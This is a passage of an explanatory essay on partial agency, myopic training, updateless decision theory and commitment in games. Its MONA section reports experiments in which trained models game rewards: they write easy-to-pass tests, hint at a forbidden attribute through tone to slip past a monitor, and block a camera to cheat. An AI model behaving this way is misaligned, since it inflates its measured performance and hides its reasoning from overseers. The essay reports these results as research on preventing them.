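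One explanation is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period than the inner learner does. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. The length may matter because an agent that cooperates for all T steps loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1 before the interval ends, for a net gain of T/2 − 1. This is −½ for one step, 0 for two and +4 for ten. As T grows, the net gain per step approaches the ½ that a whole-history score would give.

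But population-based training produced cooperators even with T = 1, so a longer view cannot be the only cause. The other cause is the correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperators tend to be in the better row of the table. Suppose one of five cooperators switches to defection. It earns ½ while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection puts it in the worse row, where it gets −½ and falls to the bottom of the ranking.

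Correlation can produce cooperation without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They again set the discount factor to zero, yet 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains that the estimate for cooperation can give more weight to episodes in which the previous agent cooperated, if the agent ends up in those episodes more often. But Krueger and colleagues had given each agent an artificial memory of defection and started it in the cooperative state. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect.

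The other test used forecasting. The learner had to predict two random quantities, both with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. If it forecast more than 0.5 for the second quantity, the first became constant at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. The learner kept to forecasts of zero under ordinary training, but often did not when trained with the outer loop.

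Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the agents through copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then benefits the next occupant instead of itself, so it loses its advantage over the others. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the basic learner's level, except with ten agents and an interval of one step, where up to 20% cooperation remained.

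Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users change faster. At low accuracy it caused less change than ordinary training, and it caused more only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not help here. Because the users' reactions were built into the simulation, the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect would be in a real recommender. It suggests that only fairly capable learners find the long-term gain, even when training rewards it.

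A later survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), treats auto-induced distributional shift as one of two main challenges that arise when data change between training and use. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) places context swapping, the remedy for this shift, within a general method in which designers choose the routes through which an agent has an incentive to influence the world.

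### Limiting foresight on purpose

Training that scores only the outcome is now common for language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on agents that use tools, browse the web or write code over 10 to 100 or more turns and often receive a single reward when the task ends. Some methods give every token (a small unit of text) the same share of credit. Like Shah's procedure, these methods score the end and credit everything before it, but they score a task rather than a universe-history. They can make an agent far-sighted within the task, but they give no credit for effects on later tasks.

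Even within a single task, foresight can be undesirable if the reward is faulty, because an agent may use its early steps to prepare a way of cheating later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prevent this with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing how things turn out.

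In the orchard, pruning has an immediate reward of −1. If the overseer expects it to bring five baskets next year, he adds 5 and the agent gets +4. If the agent tries an odd way of grafting that would do just as well, but the overseer sees no point in it, the agent gets −1 and drops it. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that in their model the agent has no incentive to use its actions to influence later states or rewards. They also show that myopic training finds an optimal policy if the overseer looks ahead for the agent, giving approval equal to the value that the best policy would obtain from the next state onwards.

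They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so it got a high measured score but did badly on separate, better tests. The myopically trained model scored lower but wrote better programs.

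In the second environment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the stated nationality greatly lowered the accuracy of its decisions. The myopically trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change made almost no difference.

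The third was a grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. An agent trained to look further ahead could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps training took into account and found that longer horizons made this trick more common. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without the trick.

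In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The hidden hints about nationality came back, because the approval now depended on outcomes.

A longer horizon does not always bring a higher score. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better path looks worse partway through. Even crediting an agent for a whole episode may not make it far-sighted. In an auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two bidders could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. Agents trained on whole series of auctions sometimes explored taking turns, but they settled into bidding up to their limits, just as the myopic agents did. Farquhar and colleagues suspected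 that their learning setup was the cause.

Their method prevents agents from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, and a myopic learner trained with human approval would probably never have found it. The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time could still do only limited harm, so they did not recommend the method for those systems and advised better monitoring first.

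In his 2019 exchange with Demski, Shah doubted that one could create incentives for particular kinds of partial agency, because a model able to reason might work out that full agency served its goal better. *MONA* makes the narrower claim that its method removes the incentive that training gives for multi-step cheating. Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent might still cheat for other reasons.

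It is still uncertain how well the approach works with learned approval instead of approval computed from a known good policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tried this in the grid environment with less training than the original experiments, and the agents did not learn the task well. With about a million steps, as in the original, they might learn it properly, or they might rediscover the camera trick.

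## In what sense is the resulting agent updateless?

In his second claim, Shah linked the trained agent to functional decision theory, whereas Demski linked it to updateless decision theory. The two theories are closely related, and their supporters developed them because they thought the older evidential and causal decision theories gave bad advice. Under all four, an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, but the theories differ on what to hold fixed when comparing options.

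### Four ways to compare options

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An evidential decision theorist judges an action by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent takes it. The agent's observations stay fixed, but anything correlated with the action may vary. The agent's twin makes the same choice as the agent, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

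A causal decision theorist holds fixed everything that the action does not cause. In a causal diagram, this means cutting the arrows into the action, setting the action by hand and tracing its effects. The agent's action does not affect the twin's move, so the twin cooperates with the same probability p whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating has an expected value of 2p and defecting has an expected value of 2p + 1, so the agent defects.

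Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. Both twins compute the same function, so both moves change with its output, and the agent cooperates. The agent holds fixed only what does not depend on the output. Its own observations may depend on the output, so it does not automatically hold them fixed.

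In updateless decision theory, the agent compares complete rules for responding to observations and weighs their results by its prior, the probabilities it assigned before observing anything. The prior stays fixed, but the agent's actions can still depend on what it observes, because it follows the best rule.

Two blackmail cases from Soares and Fallenstein further distinguish the theories. In the first, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, he sends a letter that asks for $100 million and explains all this. To an evidential reasoner, paying is good news because it means there is no scandal, but paying does nothing to prevent one. An agent that pays loses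 $100.2 million on average, and an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million.

In the second case, the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million within a day. The damage would cost him $150 million too, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, the agent loses less by paying, but an agent that would refuse never faces the demand.

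| Theory | Twin | Letter | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | cooperate | refuse nothing, pay | pay |
| Causal | defect | refuse | pay |
| Functional | cooperate | refuse | refuse |
| Updateless | cooperate | refuse | refuse |

A search over policies gives the same answers as the last two rows. Refusing scores −$0.6 million compared with −$100.2 million in the letter case, and 0 compared with −$100 million in the virus case. Cooperating with the twin scores 2 compared with 1, provided the twin's move changes with the agent's policy.

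### Choosing a whole mapping

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) contains the first version of updateless decision theory, although *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post does not yet use the name. Dai imagines an algorithm that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output Y. It has a list of programs that its universe might be, and preferences about how they run. It works out how they would run if it returned each possible Y on input X, then returns the Y whose results it most prefers. It never uses X to rule out a possible universe.

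Such an agent can still learn, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities. A rule for this task gives one probability for each sequence of colours drawn so far. The probability it gives after one red ball affects the score only in histories that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those histories, so the best probability to state is 4/9, the same as an agent would get by updating on the first ball.

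Updating therefore does no harm when the agent's response to an observation matters only in histories where the agent makes that observation. The virus case doesn't meet this condition, because how the agent would respond to the demand determines whether the demand ever comes.

Dai's first version evaluated one output at a time. He later noticed that it sometimes fails to coordinate, according to LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*. Suppose someone copies an agent, gives one copy the input 1 and the other the input 2, and pays each copy $10 if one answers A and the other answers B. The value of answering A to input 1 depends on the algorithm's answer to input 2, and vice versa. Nothing favours either letter, so both copies may answer A. Some defenders of the first version replied that an agent with the right beliefs about its other answer would coordinate, but they did not explain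 where it would get those beliefs.

Dai's correction, which he posted in 2010, was to choose the answers to all inputs together. There are four mappings from the two inputs to the two letters, and two of them earn $10. If both copies break the tie alphabetically, they find the same mapping and each reads off its own answer. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

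EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The sum runs over possible histories E, where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements the mapping f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best mapping f* without using its input, and when it receives input X, it returns f*(X).

Shah's J is the same sum. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, the simulations supply the probabilities M, and the final score is U. With the same M and U, his search and Dai's corrected theory therefore choose the same mapping, apart from ties. Whether Shah's second claim holds depends on M, and so on which histories the trainer simulates and how those histories change with the policy.

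### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard test of updatelessness in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.) The coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money.

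A policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 under the prior, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After the coin lands heads, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse then, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked before the toss, as *Updateless Decision Theory* points out.

Dai writes the problem as a short program that uses the agent's algorithm twice. After heads, the program runs the algorithm to determine whether the agent pays, and after tails, Omega's predictor examines the algorithm to determine what the agent would have done after heads. The entry for "heads" therefore affects both histories, and the agent pays because it never discards the tails history.

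### One history or many

Whether Shah's agent would pay in counterfactual mugging depends on which histories are simulated when several are possible, and his comment did not specify this.

If the coin lands heads in every simulated history, an agent that pays scores −$100 and an agent that refuses scores $0. The procedure then produces an agent that refuses, because no score includes the $10,000. If a fraction p of the simulated histories have tails, an agent that pays scores 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars on average. This is positive when p is greater than 1/101, so the procedure then produces an agent that pays.

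A physically random coin poses no difficulty, because the score averages over both outcomes. But the original problem stipulates a deterministic coin, so a perfect simulation from the true starting state would give heads every time. To get any tails, the trainer would have to deliberately vary the starting state to represent the agent's ignorance, which the trainer doesn't share.

Training on a single history still produces some updateless behaviour. In the virus case, the score is 0 for a policy of refusing and −$100 million for a policy of paying, even if the trainer simulates only one starting state. The policy determines whether the demand arrives, so both possibilities come up during the search.

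A symmetric version of the mugging shows more precisely what an agent can learn from a single history. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads ($) | Tails ($) | Average ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
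| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to always pay if the trainer simulates both outcomes, but to pay only on tails if he simulates only heads. In the second case, the agent is willing to pay on tails, which never occurs, because Omega rewards this willingness when the coin lands heads. It is unwilling to pay on heads, the situation it actually faces.

So the agent is updateless about whatever varies across the simulations, and it takes into account how others predict it within each one. When Shah simulates only heads, the formula above still describes his agent, because an updateless agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 1 would also refuse Omega. For the agent to act on the prior of somebody who doesn't know how the coin will land, the trainer has to simulate both outcomes.

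### When the coin is a digit of pi

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the billionth decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Someone who has not computed the digit might give each possibility a probability of ½, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950.

Neither Shah's comment nor Dai's post discusses this case, so what follows is an inference from the definition of the procedure. A correct simulator computes the same digit in every run, however much the trainer varies the starting state. If the digit is even, paying always scores −$100, and the agent learns to refuse. To reward paying, the trainer would have to simulate a universe with false arithmetic or tamper with Omega's calculation in some runs.

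He could also have Omega use a different digit in each history. If the agent does not learn the digit's position, it cannot tell positions with even digits from those with odd digits, and if half the digits are even, paying is worth $4,950 on average. But if Omega announces the position, the policy has a separate entry for each position. The best policy is then to refuse wherever the digit is even and be willing to pay wherever it is odd. This policy averages $5,000, and the agent never pays because Omega only asks when the digit is even.

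This policy has, in effect, the digits of pi built into it. Unlimited optimization has removed the agent's uncertainty about mathematics. An agent too small to store or compute the digits would have to respond the same way at every position, and would do best by paying. So Shah's instruction to ignore difficulties with optimization changes how the agent behaves here, as well as how long the search takes.

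Dai called handling uncertainty about logic and mathematics an open problem, and assumed that his algorithm had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for it. Five years later, Soares and Fallenstein still knew of no satisfactory theory. Updatelessness adds another difficulty, because the agent has to act on a prior from before it knew the digit. A prior that includes all of arithmetic already determines the digit, so someone has to decide how much mathematics to leave out.

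### What changes along with the policy

The trainer avoids one problem that updateless theorists have not solved, which is how to reason about what would happen if a deterministic algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return. That supposition is mathematically false. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) describes two ways of handling such suppositions.

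The first adds a node for the algorithm to a causal diagram, so that one can change the algorithm's output and follow the consequences. But nobody has a general method for drawing the diagram, which would have to show, for example, that two programs in different languages compute the same thing. The second goes through the outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that some action leads to each. Suppose it is applied to a program that always returns "Low". One can prove that the program does not return "Medium", and since anything follows from a falsehood, one can also prove that if it returned "Medium", it would get the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein report that this does not happen when the proof-searching algorithm is applied to itself, but the method still does not extend to environments that involve chance.

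Shah's trainer puts a different policy into the universe and runs it, so he doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. But he has to decide which parts of the universe count as the agent, and this affects the result. Suppose somebody copies the agent at noon and the two copies then play the prisoner's dilemma. Each new policy goes into both copies, so cooperating scores 2, defecting scores 1, and the agent learns to cooperate. Now suppose instead that the agent has a twin that has existed since the beginning of the universe as a separate object with the same program. If the trainer changes only one of them, the other still cooperates with some fixed probability p. Defecting then scores 2p + 1 and cooperating scores 2p, as in the causal calculation.

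Predictors raise the same issue. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. If the trainer replaces the agent's policy but not its genes, the prediction is the same in every run, so the agent learns to take both boxes.

Soares and Fallenstein find a similar limit in causal agents that can modify themselves. Such an agent will prepare itself for a predictor who copies its program tomorrow, but not for one who copied it yesterday, because nothing it does now can change that copy. They show that the agent might even pay to avoid a modification that would protect it from blackmail. Shah's trainer can go back to the beginning of the universe, so his training accounts for all copying within it, but not for any copy he treats as part of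 the fixed background. Shah's claim about functional decision theory therefore holds only if the predictions change with the policy from one run to the next.

### Objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He finds functional decision theory's advice absurd. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You would have been less likely to face blackmail if you were the sort of person who refuses, but you are already facing it, so you can no longer avoid it.

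Whether an updateless agent disagrees with Schwarz depends on the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose ruin costs $1 million, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000e on average. If the blackmailer wrongly approaches more than one refuser in a million, paying is the better policy even when judged in advance. The two views disagree only below that rate, where an updateless agent that is approached by mistake accepts ruin to save $1. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

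Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Those who refuse do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this, and describes it as the problem of an engineer who wants to build the agent with the highest lifetime utility. Shah has the same problem, so one can agree with Schwarz about what is rational for somebody facing blackmail and still accept that the procedure would produce an agent that refuses to pay.

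Schwarz adds that even the engineer should not always choose functional decision theory, because somebody might punish agents for using it. The procedure would select some other agent in such a universe, so this objection does not count against it. But the objection shows that an agent's policy may not describe it fully enough. If others react to how an agent reasons as well as to what it does, two agents with the same policy can get different scores, and the trainer would have to search over programs, as Orseau and Ring proposed.

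Another of Schwarz's cases shows a difference between functional decision theory and the procedure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So, on Schwarz's reading, the theory advises him to have children.

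Suppose the man's life is worth 10 without children and 4 with them, and not existing is worth 0. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance his father followed the theory, and that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. If the theory advises having children, the man gets 4. If it advises against, he gets 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. Under Shah's trainer, though, the father is a separate agent whose choice is the same in every run. The man therefore exists whatever policy he has, and he scores 10 without children and 4 with them. He would have children, as his father did, only if the trainer put the same policy into both.

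Another objection is that whether the agent should pay Omega depends on the prior. Suppose a rival of Omega fines people $10,000 if they would pay Omega. If Omega's coin tosses make up a fraction a of the simulated histories and the rival's visits make up a fraction b, paying is worth 4,950a − 10,000b dollars. The agent should therefore refuse Omega if the rival's visits are even half as common as the coin tosses. This remains true after the agent meets Omega, because an updateless agent still counts the histories in which it meets the rival instead.

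Agents that update also start from a prior, but evidence often brings them closer together. Two updateless agents with different priors may keep treating Omega differently no matter how much evidence they share. For Shah's agent, the prior is whatever range of histories the trainer chose to simulate, and nothing the agent observes during its life can correct that choice. If the universe has objective chances, a trainer with a perfect simulator can use those, but he has no such standard for uncertainty about the starting state or about mathematics.

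Some supporters defend a more modest version of these theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents the same recommendations as ways to cooperate with one's past self, a reason that comes from outside decision theory. On this view, someone who pays Omega is keeping a deal that their earlier self would have wanted. For Shah's agent, the trainer takes the place of the earlier self.

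### Different reasoning behind the same policy

In Shah's procedure, a fixed habit of paying Omega scores as well as a proof that paying is best.

Schwarz points out that changing what a causal reasoner cares about can also make it behave this way. Suppose an agent in the twin's dilemma values the sum of both payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4 to it and defecting 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. It therefore cooperates whatever it believes about its twin. Similarly, an agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

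A selfish causal reasoner can reach the same policy if it is unsure whether it is the original agent or a copy. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of it and telling the copy that the coin landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" is then equally likely to be the original or the copy. Paying loses $100 if it is the original and causes Omega to hand over $10,000 if it is the copy. As long as the copy cares about the original's money, paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the coin toss.

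Cooper and colleagues asked how far this idea extends. They start from generalised thirding, a rule under which an agent's credence that it is at a given place is proportional to the number of instances of itself it expects there. A causal reasoner endorses a policy if it sees no gain in acting differently at its current place when it expects to follow the policy everywhere else. Earlier work had shown that if all the predictors work by running exact copies of the reasoner, a causal reasoner using this rule always endorses the policy that is best in advance.

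Many predictors do not work by running a copy of the agent, so Cooper and colleagues extend the rule to weight each place by how strongly the behaviour there responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that if this response is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, a causal reasoner whose beliefs use these weights endorses the best policy. More generally, it endorses a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action raises expected utility at a positive rate.

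Like any gradient method, this can stop at a local optimum that isn't the best policy. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on heads. On tails, it runs two copies of the agent, each with its own randomness, and gives $100 only if both pay. An agent that pays with probability θ gets ½(100θ² − 101θ) on average, so never paying earns 0 and always paying loses 50 cents. But an agent that expects always to pay will endorse paying. It has a 2/3 credence in being one of the copies, where paying earns $100 because the other copy also pays, and a 1/3 credence in being the original, where paying costs $101. Paying therefore appears to gain $33 on average.

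In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the agent endorses even the worst policy. A prisoner plays against a twin who reasons much as she does but is more hesitant. The twin counts as cooperating only after choosing to cooperate on two occasions, the second with no memory of the first. The best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, earns about 2.19 on average. A causal reasoner also endorses never cooperating, which earns about 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time, which earns about 1.68, the lowest payoff of any policy.

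The approach requires the predictors' random choices to be independent of one another once their policies are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that they cannot drop this assumption. It also requires predictions to vary continuously with the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some discontinuous predictors, no reasonable beliefs about one's location lead a causal reasoner to endorse the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist and gives no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise.

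The predictor that fills the opaque box only if θ is at least 0.9 shows the source of the difficulty. The best policy is θ = 0.9, so the agent sometimes takes one box and sometimes both, and a causal reasoner will endorse this only if the two actions seem equally good. If it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains $1,000, and some credence in being part of the prediction could exactly balance that gain. If the transparent box held $2,000, the best policy would still be 0.9, but the same credence would no longer balance the larger gain, so the agent would need to change its beliefs about where it is because of the amount of money in the box.

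## Why does it exploit other agents' beliefs instead of playing a Nash equilibrium?

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging follow fixed rules. In Shah's third claim, the predictor is another player that has its own goal and acts on what it expects the agent to do. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows what an agent can gain from such a player, using a game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

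| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the column player does, the row player gets 1 more from U than from D. If the column player expects U, he does best with L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore U and L, which gives each player 1.

Now suppose that the column player correctly predicts the row player's policy and responds to it. Let θ be the probability that she plays D. He gets θ on average from R and 1 − θ from L, so he chooses R if θ is above ½. If he also chooses R at exactly ½, her average payoff is

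J(θ) = 1 − θ for θ < ½, and 3 − θ for θ ≥ ½.

She earns 2 by always playing D. An even mix of U and D earns 2.5, which is the most any policy can earn.

The even mix is part of a Nash equilibrium only if the agent can't do better by changing its strategy while the column player keeps playing R. Always playing U against R would give a payoff of 3, which is better, so the even mix fails this test. In the notation F(θ, φ), the test uses only the direct slope, which is −1 everywhere. Shah's trainer never records the payoff of 3, because whenever the agent always plays U, the column player predicts it and plays L.

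Part of the row player's gain comes with a loss for the column player. When she always plays D, she gains an extra unit and he still gets 1, as he would in equilibrium. When she mixes evenly, he gets only ½.

The even mix works only if the column player predicts the row player's policy and not her actual move. If he foresees each move, he answers U with L and D with R, so the even mix earns her ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, and she does best by always playing D, which earns 2. Conitzer draws the same distinction between committing to a mixed strategy and randomising over which pure strategy to commit to. He also notes that announcing D achieves nothing, because the row player would still gain by switching to U and the column player knows it. Shah's agent doesn't have to announce anything, because its policy is fixed before the history begins and the other player predicts that policy.

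Conitzer points out that the commitment outcome is an equilibrium of a larger game, in which the row player first chooses a probability and the column player sees it before moving. Shah's contrast with Nash equilibrium therefore applies to the original game, in which both players move at once.

### Opponents with mistaken or outdated beliefs

Shah claims that the agent exploits whatever beliefs the other player has, and correct prediction is only a special case. Suppose the two play ten rounds, and the column player expects the row player to keep choosing each move as often as she has so far. He starts with R and chooses R whenever she has played D at least half the time.

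If she always plays U, she earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 12 in total. If she alternates D and U, D never falls below half of the moves he has seen, so he plays R throughout and she earns 5 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 25. No other sequence does better. The column player gets 5, although he could have had 10 by noticing the pattern.

Other beliefs call for other policies. In the table below, a column player who relies on earlier moves again starts with R.

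| What the column player relies on | Row player's best policy | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of D in each round | Mix evenly every round | 25 on average |
| Her actual move in each round | Always D | 20 |
| Her past frequency of D | Alternate D and U | 25 |
| Her previous move | D nine times, then U | 21 |
| Her first move only | D once, then U nine times | 29 |
| A fixed belief that she plays D | Always U | 30 |
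| A fixed belief that she plays U | Always U | 10 |

When the column player's belief is fixed, the row player's policy can't change it, so she plays the best response to what he does. If he is convinced that she plays U, he is right, and they play the Nash equilibrium in every round. In any game, if the agent cannot change the others' beliefs and those beliefs are correct, all players are responding as well as they can to what the others actually do, which is a Nash equilibrium. Shah's statement that the agent will not play a Nash equilibrium is thus too strong, because the agent will play one when it has no better option.

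### Chicken

Demski's example in *Partial Agency* is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. In the version used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), both drivers get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −100.

This game has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight 1% of the time and earns −0.01 on average. Demski remarked that a driver can win at chicken by going straight more often than is myopically rational. If one driver goes straight 2% of the time and the other correctly predicts this, the other always swerves, so the first earns 0.02 on average. If the first driver always goes straight and the other predicts it, the first earns 1.

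But "one goes straight, the other swerves" is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither driver would gain by changing his own move. In chicken, the procedure picks the equilibrium that is best for its agent. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in two-player games without certain coincidental ties, if the best strategy to commit to is pure, that strategy and the other player's best response form a Nash equilibrium. The result does not apply to Conitzer's game, where the best commitment is a mixed strategy.

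### What commitment is worth

Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the one who responds the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair, made up of a mixed strategy for the leader and a best response by the follower, that gives the leader the highest payoff of any such pair. That payoff is the commitment payoff, which is 2.5 in Conitzer's game.

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to her part of that equilibrium and the follower's part is still a best response. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove the more general result that the set of the leader's payoffs is at least as good for her as the set of her payoffs in Nash equilibria or in correlated equilibria, where a mediator recommends moves and neither player gains by disobeying.

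How the follower breaks ties matters for Shah's procedure. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) assumes that the follower breaks them in the leader's favor. If the column player instead chose L when the row player plays D exactly half the time, the row player would have to play D slightly more often. Playing D 51% of the time earns 2.49 and 50.1% earns 2.499, but no policy reaches 2.5, so again there would be no optimal policy.

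Conitzer describes an efficient way to find the leader's best commitment. For each possible follower response, the method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make it a best response, then picks the best of these mixtures. In the example, L is a best response when θ is at most ½, and the row player can then get at most 1. R is a best response when θ is at least ½, and she can then get at most 2.5. Each search is a linear program, so the total time grows polynomially with the size of the game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, so using the prediction channel can make the leader's problem easier to solve.

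These results assume that the follower knows the leader's mixture exactly. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) considers followers who can tell only some of the leader's strategies apart. Letting them distinguish more strategies never lowers the leader's payoff, and can raise it sharply when the leader has almost no commitment power or almost full commitment power.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who see only a limited number of the leader's past plays, and finds that the ideal commitment can be a poor choice against them. In Conitzer's game, suppose the column player sees a sample of plays and responds to whichever row was more common. If the sample has an odd number of plays, an even mix produces a majority of U half the time, so it earns only 1.5 however large the sample is. If he sees one play, the row player does best by always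 playing D, which earns 2. If he sees 101, she can earn about 2.37 by playing D about 62% of the time. A trainer with a perfect simulator would find these safer mixtures without any theory of sampling, since the column player's mistakes would lower the scores of the riskier ones.

### Zero-sum games

Committing to a strategy doesn't help when one player's gain is always the other's loss and the other player predicts and responds perfectly. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If she shows heads 60% of the time and her opponent knows it, he always shows tails, and she loses 0.2 per round on average. Her best commitment is to show heads half the time, which averages 0 and is also her Nash equilibrium strategy. As Conitzer explains, optimal commitments and Nash equilibrium strategies coincide in every two-player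 zero-sum game, because the response that is best for the other player is also the worst for the player who commits.

If an imperfect opponent always responds to past frequencies, the trained agent can learn his rule, predict each move and win all ten rounds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* gives a zero-sum example in which the leader gets more than her commitment payoff because the follower has seen only a few plays. This advantage shrinks exponentially as he sees more.

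### Reputation

A player may also get the benefits of commitment against opponents who cannot inspect her policy, if she plays for long enough. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to her being someone who always plays the pure strategy she would most like to commit to. Then her payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game exceeds a bound. As her discount factor approaches 1, this bound approaches what she would earn by committing to that strategy. In Conitzer's game the limit is 2, which she gets by always playing D, rather than the 2.5 she gets by mixing.

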